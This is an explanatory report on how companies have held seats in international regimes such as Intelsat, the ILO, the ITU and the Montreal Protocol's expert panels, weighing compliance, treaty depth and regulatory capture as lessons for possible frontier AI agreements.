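# Industry seats in international regimes and what they imply for frontier AI agreements

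## What a firm's seat is, and how compliance differs from capture

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines by which states govern one issue together, with or without a treaty. Regimes exist for civil aviation, merchant shipping, rough diamonds and ozone-depleting chemicals. The standard academic definition, from Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), covers principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, so it includes habits of consultation as well as legal texts.

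Companies have held formal roles in many international regimes. Their record matters for AI because private companies design nearly all of the most powerful models (Baker 2024, *International law and advanced AI*) and train them on privately made chips. An agreement among states would achieve little unless it changed what those companies do.

A party to a treaty is an actor that the treaty binds in its own name. Parties are normally states and rarely companies, so a treaty's rules usually reach a company through national law. For example, a government promises other governments that it will cut a pollutant, its parliament writes the promise into law, and a national agency inspects factories and fines owners who break it. If the agency does nothing, other governments can complain to the state but usually have no direct claim on the factory. A treaty can also place duties on corporations directly.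 Baker calls this approach less common and expects states would still do most of the enforcement.

The arrangement assumes that governments understand the industry well enough to write workable rules for it, but often they do not. Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017) attributes the growing presence of firms in international rule-making to this gap in expertise. Products became more complex and changed faster, trade created demand for common standards, and regulators turned to the people who knew the technology.

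### The kinds of seat

A seat is any recognised role that a firm or trade body holds in a regime. Seats differ in what they allow the holder to do.

| Role | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Sign an agreement and take on duties in its own name | Telephone companies signed the operating agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat |
| Voting member | Vote on rules or budgets | Employers' delegates vote beside governments and unions in the International Labour Organization |
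| Observer | Attend, speak and submit papers, without a vote | The World Diamond Council sits in on the Kimberley Process, the scheme against conflict diamonds |
| Member of a state's delegation | Sit with a government and help to form its position | Shipping company staff attend the UN's maritime body in national delegations |
| Expert in a personal capacity | Advise on facts and feasibility, formally on behalf of no employer | Industry engineers assess substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals |
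| Inspector acting for a state | Check others and issue certificates that a government accepts | Classification societies, private bodies that survey ships, certify them for the country of registration |
| Outside lobbyist | Press officials from outside, with no recognised role | Tobacco companies lobby over health rules that they have no part in writing |

The lobbyist, who holds no seat, is the baseline. Firms without a seat still have influence, so the effect of a seat is only what it adds to the lobbying that would have happened anyway.

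One company can fill several of these roles at once. Its engineer may serve on a panel while its trade association observes the negotiations and its lawyers advise a friendly delegation. A role's formal rank does not determine its influence. One vote among a hundred has little influence under majority voting but a great deal under a consensus rule, where any participant entitled to object can stop a proposal. An expert has no vote, but if governments will ban a chemical only once a substitute exists, the expert who judges whether one exists has a large influence on when the ban begins.

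### Compliance and depth

Compliance is the degree to which those bound by a rule follow it. People who want to show that a regime works usually cite its compliance rate, which is often high. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explained why a high rate can mislead. States choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that the negotiators asked for little.

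Downs and colleagues use the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more mistakes in a district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters than in one that has cut none, and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless, because she hasn't noticed that the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier pieces. She needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues proposed depth, meaning how far a rule requires behaviour to change from what would have happened without it.

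Suppose one regime requires a 10% cut in a pollutant and firms deliver 95% of that cut, so emissions fall by 9.5%. Another regime requires a 50% cut and firms deliver 70% of it, so emissions fall by 35%. The first regime looks better on compliance alone, but the second removes more than three times as much pollution. These figures assume that emissions would otherwise have stayed level. If cheaper technology would have reduced them by 8% anyway, the first regime adds 1.5 percentage points to the reduction and the second adds 27.

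Depth also makes cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that each charge 100% tariffs and can agree to lower them. Either state can gain by quietly raising its own tariff again, and the other can punish it by abandoning the deal for some number of periods. The threat works if

D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(C − N)

where C is what a state earns in each period when both comply, D what it earns in the period when it cheats, N what it earns without a deal, T the length of the punishment, and δ the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating on the left rises faster than the benefit of the deal on the right. With δ at 0.95, a 5% tariff cut needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment, which at that value of δ weighs as much as nineteen periods of lost benefit, cannot hold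 a cut deeper than about 37%.

Real agreements gave the argument some support. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet missile launchers near existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so keeping to the limits took little effort. Oil tanker rules show how depth and compliance can go together. For two decades ships ignored the limits on dumping oily water at sea. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, an expensive change, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could now check a ship's certificate and detain any ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

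The opposing view, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, holds that states generally intend to comply. On this view, breaches come from vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or economic change that nobody controls, and the remedy is help and transparency. The dispute remains open in part because measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it, and Downs and colleagues admit that any such estimate is crude. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

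That concession counts both for and against giving firms a seat. A company that develops a cheap substitute can make a demanding rule easy to keep, and a seat may bring the substitute to governments' attention sooner. But a company that knows a substitute is coming can also seem generous by offering to accept a limit it would have met anyway.

### Capture

The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, has published more than one definition of capture. Its *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) describes public decisions that consistently or repeatedly go against the public interest and towards a specific interest. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) takes a broader definition from the OECD, covering any situation where decisions "mainly reflect the interests of a narrow interest group". Both definitions concern the decisions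 themselves. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which Wallach quotes in a review of their work, that the result must have come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

A government may protect its airlines because it wants the jobs and tax revenue, without any airline having asked. Under the broader OECD definition, the resulting rule would be capture if it mainly served the airlines, while Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the airlines had worked for it. Few international bodies keep public records good enough to establish intent, so the OECD definition is more usable here, as long as nobody treats a finding of capture as proof of who caused it.

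An industry that writes its own rule will probably follow it, so compliance can be near-perfect even when capture is complete. A rule that demands little does not prove capture, since governments often want little for reasons of their own. A strict rule can also serve a narrow interest if the burden falls on somebody else. Berman gives the example of the International Conference on Harmonisation, in which American, European and Japanese drug regulators set demanding testing standards together with the makers of patented medicines. Regulators then applied the standards to generic copies as well, although experts considered them unnecessary for generics. This raised the costs of competitors who had no comparable seat.

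Every case therefore raises three questions: how much the rule required beyond what firms would have done anyway, whether the firms complied, and whether their seat changed either the requirement or their compliance.

### Why rules might bend towards an industry

The best-known theory concerns national regulation. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) The state can compel people, which no company can do. An industry may want a subsidy, but newcomers will arrive to share it, so the industry has more to gain from barriers that keep them out. It may also want curbs on rival products or official support for fixed prices. For example, in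 the 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. In Stigler's account, the public loses such contests because voting on every issue separately is impractical, so voters must leave wide discretion to their representatives.

Applied to a seat, the theory predicts that established firms will favour rules that they can meet and newcomers cannot. The theory has well-known weaknesses. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket argues that Stigler concluded too much from two brief case studies and wrote of "the industry" as if it were one actor. It adds that the United States dismantled much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking and airlines within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to explain if regulation exists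 to benefit incumbents.

Mattli and Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* that special interests can hijack regulation most easily at the international level. In their framework, a closed forum hides from the public what firms are asking for, and even an open one may change little if those harmed by a bad rule lack the information, money or motive to press for a better one. According to Berman, regulators who rely on companies for technical facts tend to adopt the companies' view of the problem, and regulators who hear mostly from companies have little to set against it. Consumer groups may observe meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, on the same formal terms as trade associations, but the trade associations far outnumber them. National laws on lobbying and conflicts of interest, though often weak, mostly have no international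 counterpart.

Divisions between firms can weaken all of these pressures. Falkner (2010) argues in *Business and global climate governance* that business has a privileged position in international politics but does not always get its way, because companies want different things. A firm with a patent on a cleaner product gains from a ban on the dirty one. An insurer may want stricter rules than the shipowner it insures. Governments that want a deep rule can look for allies among the firms likely to gain from it. It therefore matters whether a seat goes to a single trade association, whose common position may be that of its most reluctant members, or to several companies with opposing interests.

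### What the evidence can show

Firms have held a strong formal role in perhaps a dozen well-documented regimes. These regimes differ in technology, period and politics as well as in the kind of seat, so there are too few cases for any statistical method to separate the causes.

Governments also tended to give seats to firms they already depended on for knowledge, equipment or money, and that dependence would have given the firms influence even without a seat. A lenient rule in such a regime may therefore result from the dependence rather than the seat. The way governments choose firms can also make seats appear to speed up compliance. If governments invite companies that are already developing a substitute, those companies will comply quickly, but not because they were invited.

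The underlying difficulty, according to the OECD's *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025), is that nobody can usually observe the policy that would have emerged without the firms' influence. It suggests that officials instead watch the process, including who pays for research and whether small firms and consumer groups have equal access, because they can monitor these in advance. The OECD also warns that a questionable process does not always lead to a harmful result. Such signs can therefore show where the risk of capture is high but cannot show that it happened.

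The same caution applies to counts of delegates, the most common statistic in this field. InfluenceMap found that industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to one at a 2025 meeting of the UN aviation agency's environmental committee. That is a striking imbalance of access, but it does not show whose arguments prevailed, and about 69% of the delegates over four such meetings came from outside industry. *Towards a legal theory of capture* distinguishes capture less by the number of economic actors present than by whether the law-makers have come to depend on them and lost their freedom to decide otherwise.

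Researchers can get better evidence by following a particular decision. They can compare a company's written proposal with the text that governments adopted, or the company's conduct before and after it gained a seat. They can also check what the company had already planned to do, and whether governments ever adopted a rule that firms with seats had opposed. No single comparison establishes cause, but capture does not easily explain a rule that firms resisted, that cost them money and that they then obeyed.

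## Firms that signed or voted: satellites, labour and telecoms

Only a few international regimes have given companies or their representatives formal rights to sign or vote. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave them the broadest rights. Telephone companies signed one of its founding texts, paid for the satellites and voted on how to run them. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives votes to employers' representatives, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits companies as members but leaves its treaties to governments.

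### Two linked agreements for one satellite system

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests a body like Intelsat for building advanced AI, US officials expected AT&T to serve the busy routes to Europe and neglect poorer countries, where Washington was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with shareholders, to set up a worldwide system with foreign partners. Half of its shares went to telephone carriers and half to the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

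The partners wrote two texts, one for governments and one for whoever would run the business. The first pair dates from August 1964, and the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains both. Permanent versions took effect in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), each state party had to sign a companion Operating Agreement or name a public or private telecoms body to sign it. Most governments chose their state-owned post and telephone offices, as Katkin (2005) explains in *Communication Breakdown?*, but the United States chose COMSAT.

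A company that signed took on duties that Intelsat's other members could enforce against it directly, not only through its government. A signatory that was three months late with a payment automatically lost its rights. If it had still not paid after another three months, and its government had not named a replacement, Intelsat's board could recommend its removal to a meeting of all the signatories.

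### Votes in proportion to use

Intelsat's member governments met every two years in an Assembly of Parties, with one vote each, to settle general policy. The signatories also had one vote each at their own annual meeting. But a smaller Board of Governors bought the satellites, set the prices and approved the budget. Each signatory's share of the board's votes roughly matched its share of Intelsat's traffic, as did the share of capital it supplied and the share of returns it received. In 1999, 22% of the traffic began or ended in the United States, so COMSAT, the US signatory, held 22% of the investment and of the board's votes.

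The early rules favoured the Americans much more. They began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' shares kept the American share from ever falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points beyond the American share, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

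The permanent rules capped any governor's share of the vote at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. The board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, a proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the weighted votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares.

Suppose the board had 24 governors and COMSAT held 40% of the votes. If COMSAT objected to a proposal, the others would have only 60%, less than the two-thirds needed to pass it by share of votes. They could still pass it if 21 governors supported it, so COMSAT needed three allies to be sure of blocking it. With its 1999 share of 22%, COMSAT could no longer block a two-thirds vote alone.

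### What COMSAT gained from two roles

COMSAT both represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the system. In the early years it ran the satellite programme and awarded the contracts, while holding a majority of votes on the committee that supervised its work as manager. The permanent Agreement gave it a further six-year management contract. During the first part of that period, Intelsat's chief administrator, the Secretary General, could observe major contract negotiations but could not join them or supervise COMSAT.

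COMSAT also had privileges at home. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes it as the only American company allowed to buy capacity directly from Intelsat and resell it. From 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, made AT&T divide its transatlantic traffic reasonably evenly between cables and satellites. In return, COMSAT had to vote as three government agencies instructed, after they had heard its views, and the FCC controlled its prices and rate of return.

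These instructions make it hard to measure how much influence COMSAT had as a company, but the negotiations over the permanent rules give some evidence. COMSAT sent representatives as part of the US delegation. Abbott Washburn, who chaired both the delegation and the conference, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that COMSAT's chief negotiator fought hard for the company. COMSAT nevertheless lost its majority and, after the transition, its position as manager. By then Intelsat had grown from a small group of mostly industrialised countries to more than 70 members, who did not want an American company running it. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers had recognised that the change was inevitable. COMSAT may have secured a slower handover through its seat, but the US government might have obtained the same terms for it anyway.

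### Limits on rival satellites

Intelsat charged the same rates for a given service everywhere, so a rival could take the busiest routes and leave Intelsat to serve the expensive ones. The Agreement therefore required any member planning a separate international system for public telecoms to consult the Assembly first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. For purely domestic public systems, the Agreement required only a check for technical compatibility.

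Katkin describes the harm test as a veto that Intelsat probably could not enforce. The Agreement provided only for recommendations, which Washburn says was deliberate. European governments wanted room for a regional system, while the United States wanted a single global one. After weeks of argument, the negotiators allowed regional systems but required a review of them, with no penalty for ignoring its result. Intelsat later accepted regional systems in Europe, South-East Asia and the Middle East.

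The United States changed sides in 1984, when President Reagan declared that international satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest. Every other Intelsat member backed a resolution urging members not to take part in rival links between the United States and Europe, but the FCC still authorised one. The American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. The United States still required new operators to consult Intelsat and at first kept them out of the public telephone network. Intelsat gradually accepted more competition, and a State Department official told GAO that American pressure was the reason.

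Members largely followed the consultation procedure, but it did not oblige them to change their plans. National regulators probably protected Intelsat more effectively than this procedure did. According to FCC data, 71% of signatories also decided which satellite companies could enter their home markets. Rival operators complained to GAO that they were charged high fees for ground stations, refused connections to telephone networks and denied radio frequencies. When one competitor sued COMSAT under American antitrust law, a federal appeals court held that COMSAT was immune for its decisions as a member of Intelsat.

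This fits Stigler's prediction that established firms will seek barriers to newcomers. But Intelsat also used its protected revenue to serve countries that a purely commercial operator might have ignored, so the restrictions benefited those countries as well as the signatories.

### What Intelsat delivered, and why its members sold it

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and completed its global system in 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing. By 2000 it served 214 countries and territories. Forethought argues that AT&T would otherwise have built a network mainly for rich countries. If so, Intelsat made a large difference to poorer countries. But this comparison relies on AT&T's early plans, which the company never had the chance to carry out or revise.

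Competition later weakened the case for a body owned by governments and telephone companies. Undersea fibre-optic cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996, and carried telephone calls without the delay and echo of a satellite link. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit. Competitors resented Intelsat's exemption from taxes and lawsuits.

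Many of Intelsat's signatories wanted to leave the arrangement. The board complained that decisions were slow and visible to competitors, that access to investors' money was limited, and that each signatory's investment was tied to its use of the system. Signatories also faced unlimited liability, which made them cautious. In 1999 the Assembly of Parties resolved to turn Intelsat into an ordinary company. In 2000 the US Congress added pressure by threatening to shut Intelsat out of much of the American market unless it privatised on terms that favoured competition.

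The transfer began in July 2001, and private investors bought the fleet for $5 billion in January 2005. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the new owner kept serving poor countries. Katkin judged in 2005 that the safeguards were strong enough to keep every country connected.

### Employers' votes in the International Labour Organization

The ILO, founded in 1919, adopts treaties on working conditions. Each member state sends four voting delegates to its annual Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Governments choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, and all four delegates may vote differently. Individual companies are therefore represented through their associations but do not sign the treaties.

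The ILO needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a treaty, which it calls a convention. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so they cannot defeat a convention alone. If every delegate votes and the workers are in favour, the employers need just over a sixth of the government votes to block it. They have no vote on whether a state ratifies a convention, although they can lobby at home. A convention can be demanding, but governments may not join if they find it too demanding.

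Employers have more power over supervision. A committee of independent experts reviews states' reports and identifies possible breaches. Delegates from governments, employers and workers then discuss some of these cases in the Committee on Standards. In practice, the employers' and workers' groups must agree on which cases to discuss, so either group can stop the committee's work by refusing to agree.

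Employers used their seats at the International Labour Organization (ILO) in a dispute over the right to strike. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* notes that 157 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified Convention 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, which never mentions strikes. The ILO's experts suggested in 1959 that banning strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that it covered strike action. Employers had begun to challenge that reading in 1989, arguing that the experts had no authority to interpret conventions.

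In 2012 the employers' group refused to discuss cases involving Convention 87 or strikes. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the two groups could not agree on a list of cases, and the committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year. It later resumed its work but stopped addressing the right to strike in its conclusions on Convention 87. This is unusually direct evidence of a seat's effect, because the employers stated their objection and stopped a specific activity by withholding their agreement. Some governments also rejected the experts' reading of the convention.

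The employers had argued in 2013 that only the International Court of Justice could interpret ILO conventions. Ten years later the workers' group asked the ILO's Governing Body to put the question to the Court. Employers hold 14 of that body's 56 seats, too few to block a majority. The Governing Body dropped a second question, about the experts' powers, and then voted for the referral in November 2023. The Court normally hears only states and international organisations in such cases, but because of the ILO's structure it also invited employers' and workers' organisations to present arguments.

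On 21 May 2026 the Court concluded by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The convention allows workers' organisations to organise their activities in defence of their members' interests, and the Court found that striking falls within the ordinary meaning of "activities". It also found support in human rights treaties and the long-standing views of ILO supervisory bodies. Some participants wanted the negotiating records to carry special weight because employers, workers and governments had written the convention together. The Court refused, so helping to draft a convention gives employers no special control over how it is later interpreted.

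The opinion is not binding, as CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* points out, and it leaves open when and how workers may strike. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (July 2026) therefore predicts that the argument will continue. Employers failed to keep the right out of the convention, but for more than a decade they stopped the committee from pressing governments to respect it.

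### Companies as members of the ITU

The ITU, which dates from 1865, coordinates telephone networks, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Companies can pay to join its sectors for radio, technical standards and development. Their engineers work beside government officials in study groups, where they propose and edit technical standards and may chair meetings. Companies also help approve many routine standards, but only member states decide on those that affect policy or regulation.

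Only states can vote on treaties such as the ITU's Radio Regulations, which determine which services may use which frequencies. Companies may attend the negotiations, often within a national delegation. The treaty binds governments, and only a government can license a transmitter on its territory or switch off one that causes interference. Giving companies votes would also give extra weight to countries with many large telecoms firms.

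A company that wants a satellite position above the equator must ask a government to apply for it, and other countries then have four months to raise concerns about interference. The first applicant has the stronger claim, so delay can put a company at a disadvantage. GAO found that the United States forwarded Intelsat's applications within a day or two, while the first two private American companies to seek international licences for such satellites waited more than five years on average for the FCC to finish with their applications.

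The ITU's technical standards are mostly voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect to other companies' equipment. Companies' engineers help shape the standards, but companies would want compatible equipment even without a seat, so high compliance is weak evidence of what membership achieves. Radio rules can be more restrictive, because they may keep an operator off frequencies it wants to use, and governments have kept the vote on those rules.

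### Services and standards rather than restraint

Firms in these regimes mainly delivered a service or applied a standard, and the rules seldom required them to sell less of their main product. Telephone companies earned money from satellite links, and equipment makers gained customers when networks could connect. Labour conventions can raise employers' costs considerably, but they govern how a company treats its workers and rarely stop it from making its product.

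Cooperation was weaker where a rule threatened something a powerful member wanted. The United States licensed competitors to Intelsat over the objections of every other member, overriding the interests of the company it had chosen as signatory. Employers used their own seat in the ILO to halt its supervision when it supported strikes.

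## Industry engineers on expert panels: the ozone treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Unlike the satellite and telecoms regimes, it required companies to stop making a profitable product. It phased out the main chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Companies were not parties to the treaty and had no vote, but their engineers sat on the expert committees that advised governments on which chemicals industry could do without, and how soon.

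### How the Montreal Protocol works

Most of the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and solvents. Halons, a related group of chemicals, were used to put out fires. As Gareau (2010) recounts in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, the 1987 text froze industrial countries' production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels. It required a cut of 20% in 1993 and a further 30% in 1998, and froze halons from 1992. Developing countries could wait ten years longer if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person.

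The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties after one year, and products containing them after about four. They also threatened to ban goods made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the finished product. A country that refused to join would therefore lose export markets. A country that obeyed the limits without joining counted as a party for trade purposes, which reduced the risk of a complaint under world trade rules. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, argues that these measures made the agreement economically binding by deterring countries from leaving the effort to others.

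In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of conversion in poorer ones. A foam factory that switches to a flammable gas, for example, may need new ventilation and electrical equipment.

Governments must review the limits at least every four years. Under the original rules, they could tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of world consumption. These adjustments bind every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Dugoua calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty.

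### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest producer of CFCs. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and destroy ozone. Producers disputed the science for a decade, but American consumers reacted quickly, and sales of CFC sprays collapsed in 1975. The government banned most of them in 1978, when cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed.

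The other half of American use, in refrigeration, foam and solvents, was harder to replace. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze it. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981) projected that a cap at the 1980 level would cost the American economy at most $342 million over the decade. But the Reagan administration neglected the issue, and in 1981 DuPont and its British competitor ICI stopped their research on substitutes. These would have cost more than CFCs, and some new studies suggested that ozone loss would be smaller than scientists had expected.

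In 1986, about three months before treaty negotiations were due to start, the main industry coalition switched from opposing international limits to supporting them. The coalition, the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, represented about 500 American producers and users, including DuPont. In March 1988, six months after governments adopted the Protocol, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

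Scientific evidence explains the second of these decisions better than the first. British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet established its cause, and the negotiators in Montreal agreed to leave it out of their discussions. Scientists attributed the loss to CFCs in March 1988, the same month as DuPont's announcement. Gareau, who is generally sceptical of the company's motives, accepts that DuPont would probably not have changed its position so easily if its own scientists had remained unconvinced.

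The prospect of regulation better explains DuPont's change of policy in 1986. A purely American limit would have restricted DuPont while European producers, who dominated exports, kept selling, whereas an international limit would have applied to both. Gareau cites the political scientist Karen Litfin's finding that DuPont changed its policy only when it believed regulation was imminent. Public pressure was probably a smaller influence by then. Dialogue Earth describes a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone loss fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

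Many accounts stress profit instead. Large producers could afford to develop substitutes and smaller competitors could not, so a ban would concentrate the market. The three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. According to Gareau, the new chemicals earned DuPont, ICI and a few others up to ten times the returns on CFCs. But companies didn't know this in 1986, and until recently DuPont and ICI had neglected the research for years. Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty whom Gareau quotes, doubts that DuPont agreed to raise its profits, because the market for substitutes was risky.

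The most plausible account combines these motives. DuPont came to expect some limits, preferred limits that also applied to its competitors, and knew it was better placed than most of them to sell substitutes. A seat on the expert panels cannot explain the change, because governments created the panels only in 1989. An American tax on CFCs cannot explain it either, though the tax probably hastened the switch. ILSR's *CFC Phaseout* puts the tax at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the CFCs.

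### The engineers' seat

The treaty requires governments to base their reviews on reports from expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes, costs and remaining uses, while separate panels cover atmospheric science and environmental effects. TEAP was formed in 1990, when two earlier panels merged, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. TEAP has about 20 members, and five committees below it do most of the detailed work. They cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and the pesticide methyl bromide.

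A national government nominates each member of the panel, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The heads of each committee choose its other members, after consulting the candidate's government. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which governments adopted in 2012, bar current government representatives to the treaty from serving. Members act in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

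Industry engineers took part from the start, because they knew whether a refrigerator would still work with a different gas. At first governments kept CFC producers off the overseeing panel, fearing obstruction, but allowed them on the committees. Most of the CFC experts came from industry. By May 2026 the panel itself included employees of AGC, a Japanese producer of fluorinated chemicals, and the air-conditioning maker Trane, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). The committees included staff from Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, and its competitor Daikin.

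The panel may not evaluate or recommend policy or judge national plans, but it can make technical recommendations when governments ask. In 2026, for example, it recommended that governments approve a Canadian method of destroying unwanted gases with superheated steam, after the method destroyed more than 99.99% of four common gases in tests. On broader questions, its reports use the phrase "parties may wish to consider". The difference between technical and policy advice is partly one of wording, because a ban often depends on whether the panel finds a workable substitute.

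Committees work by consensus and must report minority views. The panel can add comments to a committee's final report but must forward it without changing its substance, which protects inconvenient findings from later editing. Outside observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people they designate can see the drafts, so outsiders cannot see what industry members argued for.

Each member must declare relevant jobs, shares, patents, consulting work and research grants every year, say who pays for their participation, and report any important change within 30 days. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* publishes the signed declarations. One co-chair, a lung specialist, declared chairing a unit that runs clinical trials of inhalers with less harmful propellants. Another member declared consulting for trade associations, individual companies and the European Commission.

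Under the 2012 rules, working for an affected company does not disqualify anyone. A conflict exists only if a current interest would, in a reasonable person's opinion, significantly impair the member's objectivity or appear to do so, or give someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions and past jobs do not count. Members may withhold commercially confidential information, but must then stay out of all discussion of the topic. Members disclose their interests, and the judgement is left largely to their colleagues, with advice from a small group of government officials. If talks and mediation fail, three-quarters of the panel can exclude one of its members from a piece of work, while a committee's co-chairs can exclude an ordinary committee member. The Secretariat's earlier terms of reference required yearly disclosure of business interests but contained no procedure for partial exclusion.

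### Halons: from a first review to an early ban

Halons are an example of how an assessment could lead to a tighter rule. The 1987 treaty only froze halon production, because halon extinguishers protected aircraft, computer rooms and oil platforms, and no substitute worked as well. In 1989 governments convened the expert panels for the treaty's first review, and a committee of specialists examined whether users could manage with less halon.

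The committee could not agree that a complete phase-out was possible, and some members thought a cut of about 60% was the limit. But its work highlighted that fighting fires accounted for only a small fraction of halon consumption. Much of the rest escaped through avoidable discharges, and a large stock sat in existing equipment. Owners could therefore stop wasting halons and recycle what they had, long before chemists produced a good replacement.

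The committee reported its findings to the governments through the panel. In 1990 the governments agreed to halve halon production by 1995 and end it by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses. Two years later they moved the final deadline up to the start of 1994, so halon production in industrial countries stopped two years before CFC production. The governments went further than the committee had first thought feasible.

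Fire-protection engineers probably made the early date easier to accept because they knew how people used the equipment. But governments might have learned much of this from their own armed forces and fire services, and the engineers had less to lose than a company that made halons. The halon stock is still in use. At the governments' request, the panel worked with the UN aviation agency to re-estimate when recycled halon 1301 will run out, and in 2026 it gave a date of 2035, plus or minus four years.

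### Patents and production figures

If substitutes had been ready before 1987, the treaty would have required little change. Economic theory predicts that countries sign environmental agreements mainly when compliance is cheap, much as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties in general. Dugoua tested whether this was true of the ozone treaty by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of the 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua compared these counts with those for hazardous air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

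Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and their number was not growing. Afterwards, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. A more cautious method, which compares the substitutes with a combination of comparison molecules weighted to match their earlier history, gave increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

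Patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed. Dugoua reasons that they would have jumped immediately if companies had made their discoveries earlier and hidden them until the treaty created a market, because each company would have hurried to protect its inventions. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely cause, because patents grew just as much for molecules that never appeared in consumer goods. Chemists had known most of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity and adapt equipment to them.

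These results are good evidence that the treaty stimulated research. They do not isolate the effect of having engineers on the panels, because the trade measures, the American tax and the tighter limits of 1990 came within a few years of each other. The results are also consistent with a treaty that became stricter over time. Companies could meet much of the original 50% cut by recycling, reducing leaks and giving up aerosols. Research then lowered the expected cost of a full ban, which made it easier for governments to agree on one.

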